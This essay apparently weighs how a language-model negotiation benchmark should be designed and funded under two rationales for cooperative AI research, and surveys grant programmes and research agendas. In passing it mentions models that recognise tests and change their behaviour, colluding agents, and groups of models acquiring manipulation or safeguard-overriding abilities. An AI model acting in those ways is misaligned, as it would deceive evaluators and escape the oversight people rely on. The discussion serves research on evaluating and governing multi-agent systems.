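Suppose researchers ask for funding to build a benchmark in which language models negotiate over money, territory and computing power. Both reasons for cooperative AI research could justify funding it, but the benchmark would need to measure different things for each.

If the aim is to prevent conflict between people, the model should advise a person, and the benchmark should measure what the person does. The benchmark would also check whether the model correctly estimates what the other side will accept, and whether it points out that a demand could cause a war. Success would mean that people who use the model reach more agreements that last and escalate less often than people who negotiate without it. A high score for models that negotiate with each other would be little evidence of such success.

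Under the AI-conflict rationale, the models should negotiate for themselves and be able to make binding commitments. The benchmark would measure how often they make demands they can't withdraw, give up points to hurt an opponent, or refuse a deal that is fair by a standard other than their own. It would also measure how much damage they do when talks fail. Success would mean that failed talks do little damage, even if talks fail as often as before.

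The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two models. In an invented example, the two sides share 100 if they agree. When talks fail, model X fights, and each side loses 40 while outsiders lose 900. Model Y instead uses a limited contest in which each side loses 10 and outsiders lose nothing.

| Model | Agreements | Average total for the two sides | Average total including outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
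| X | 95% | 91 | 46 |
| Y | 90% | 88 | 88 |

A benchmark that counts agreements or measures the negotiators' own payoffs would rank X first. Y is the better choice for preventing conflict between AI systems. For preventing conflict between people, X might be the better adviser if the people it advised would never choose to fight in the way X does.

Researchers may not learn much from simple games in either case. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* argues that toy experiments with current language models can't provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in the real world, and proposes studying specific properties of agents instead. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* adds that a model may be especially likely to recognise a test and change its behaviour if the simulation is very unlike its normal work. It recommends breaking cooperation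 into capabilities (what a system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). Propensities also have to be judged in context. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* gives punitiveness as an example of a trait that can support cooperation in one setting and conflict in another.

Even if a model negotiates 3,000 times on the benchmark without a serious failure, its failure rate could still be high enough to cause almost a thousand failures in a million negotiations. Critch calculated that if AI systems perform some operation a million times, each operation must be about 99.99994% safe for there to be a 55% chance of avoiding disaster.

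The proposal should get funding under the AI-conflict rationale if it includes binding commitments, harm to outsiders and groups of more than two agents. Under the human-conflict rationale, it should get funding only if it also includes a trial with human negotiators. Under either rationale, the researchers should keep some scenarios secret and avoid publicly ranking models by how much they win for their owners, because developers would train their models to rank higher.

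### How current agendas set priorities

Hammond and colleagues cover both kinds of conflict in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, but organise the risks by the agents' goals and how people want them to behave. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete can collude. The paper places military uses and extortion under conflict. It also describes seven factors that can lead to these failures, including hidden information, selection during training, and problems of commitment and trust.

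Their recommendations begin with evaluation, because developers mostly test AI systems in isolation. They want tests of how models cooperate and whether groups of models acquire dangerous abilities, such as manipulation or overriding safeguards. To address commitment problems, they suggest both limiting AI systems' ability to make commitments and letting systems simulate one another. These two remedies could conflict, and the summary of their recommendations does not rank them.

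The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) also gave high priority to evaluating the capabilities and propensities that matter for cooperation. It listed both tools for democratic decision-making and the prevention of severe AI conflict as examples of work with very large benefits. But it described the foundation's focus as "AI for cooperation", as opposed to helping people cooperate to build AI. Much of the work on preventing a race between developers falls outside that focus.

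The grants that the Cooperative AI Foundation had listed by July 2025 served both aims. A Harvard project received $213,707 to support people who negotiate in humanitarian crises, and a Stockholm peace research institute received 373,000 Swedish kronor to study how interacting AI agents could affect international security. The Center on Long-Term Risk received £74,344 for its research on spite.

The 2026 call, which offers up to $10 million with several partners, is narrower. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes AI that helps people negotiate, mediate or run democratic institutions. It also excludes simple games with no credible route to realistic agents, solutions that require one party to control every agent, and cooperation training tested only on single agents or pairs. The negotiator benchmark would therefore need larger groups and realistic tools to qualify.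 The funders say that some of the excluded topics are being pursued through other channels, so exclusion doesn't mean they consider the work worthless.

Within the call, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Guidance on Research Areas* stresses realistic test environments, because progress in the other areas is hard to compare without them. Those areas are the behaviour of agent networks, the infrastructure agents use to identify themselves and make commitments, and oversight of groups of agents. The foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* also requires applicants to show that commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem, which would exclude most projects to make AI systems tougher negotiators. The funders expected to tell applicants their decisions in autumn 2026.

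The Singapore Consensus of July 2026, by Casper and Mindermann with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, approaches the subject through security and reliability. It recommends adversarial testing of several agents working together, monitoring groups of agents for coordinated misuse, and building infrastructure to trace agents' actions. These priorities overlap with both reasons for cooperative AI research. A government that can trace a cyberattack is less likely to blame the wrong country, and an AI system that can identify its counterpart knows whose promise it is relying on. But practices for managing several agents are less mature than those for single agents, and the consensus includes "multi-agent stability" among its ten principles partly as an open research problem.

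Current priorities thus fit the aim of preventing conflict between AI systems better than that of preventing conflict between people, although they mostly concern large networks of agents rather than extortion or s-risks. A researcher who wants to test AI advice on diplomats would need funding from outside the 2026 call. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* is one option because it covers negotiation and coordination between people and AI systems, as well as the prevention of collusion.
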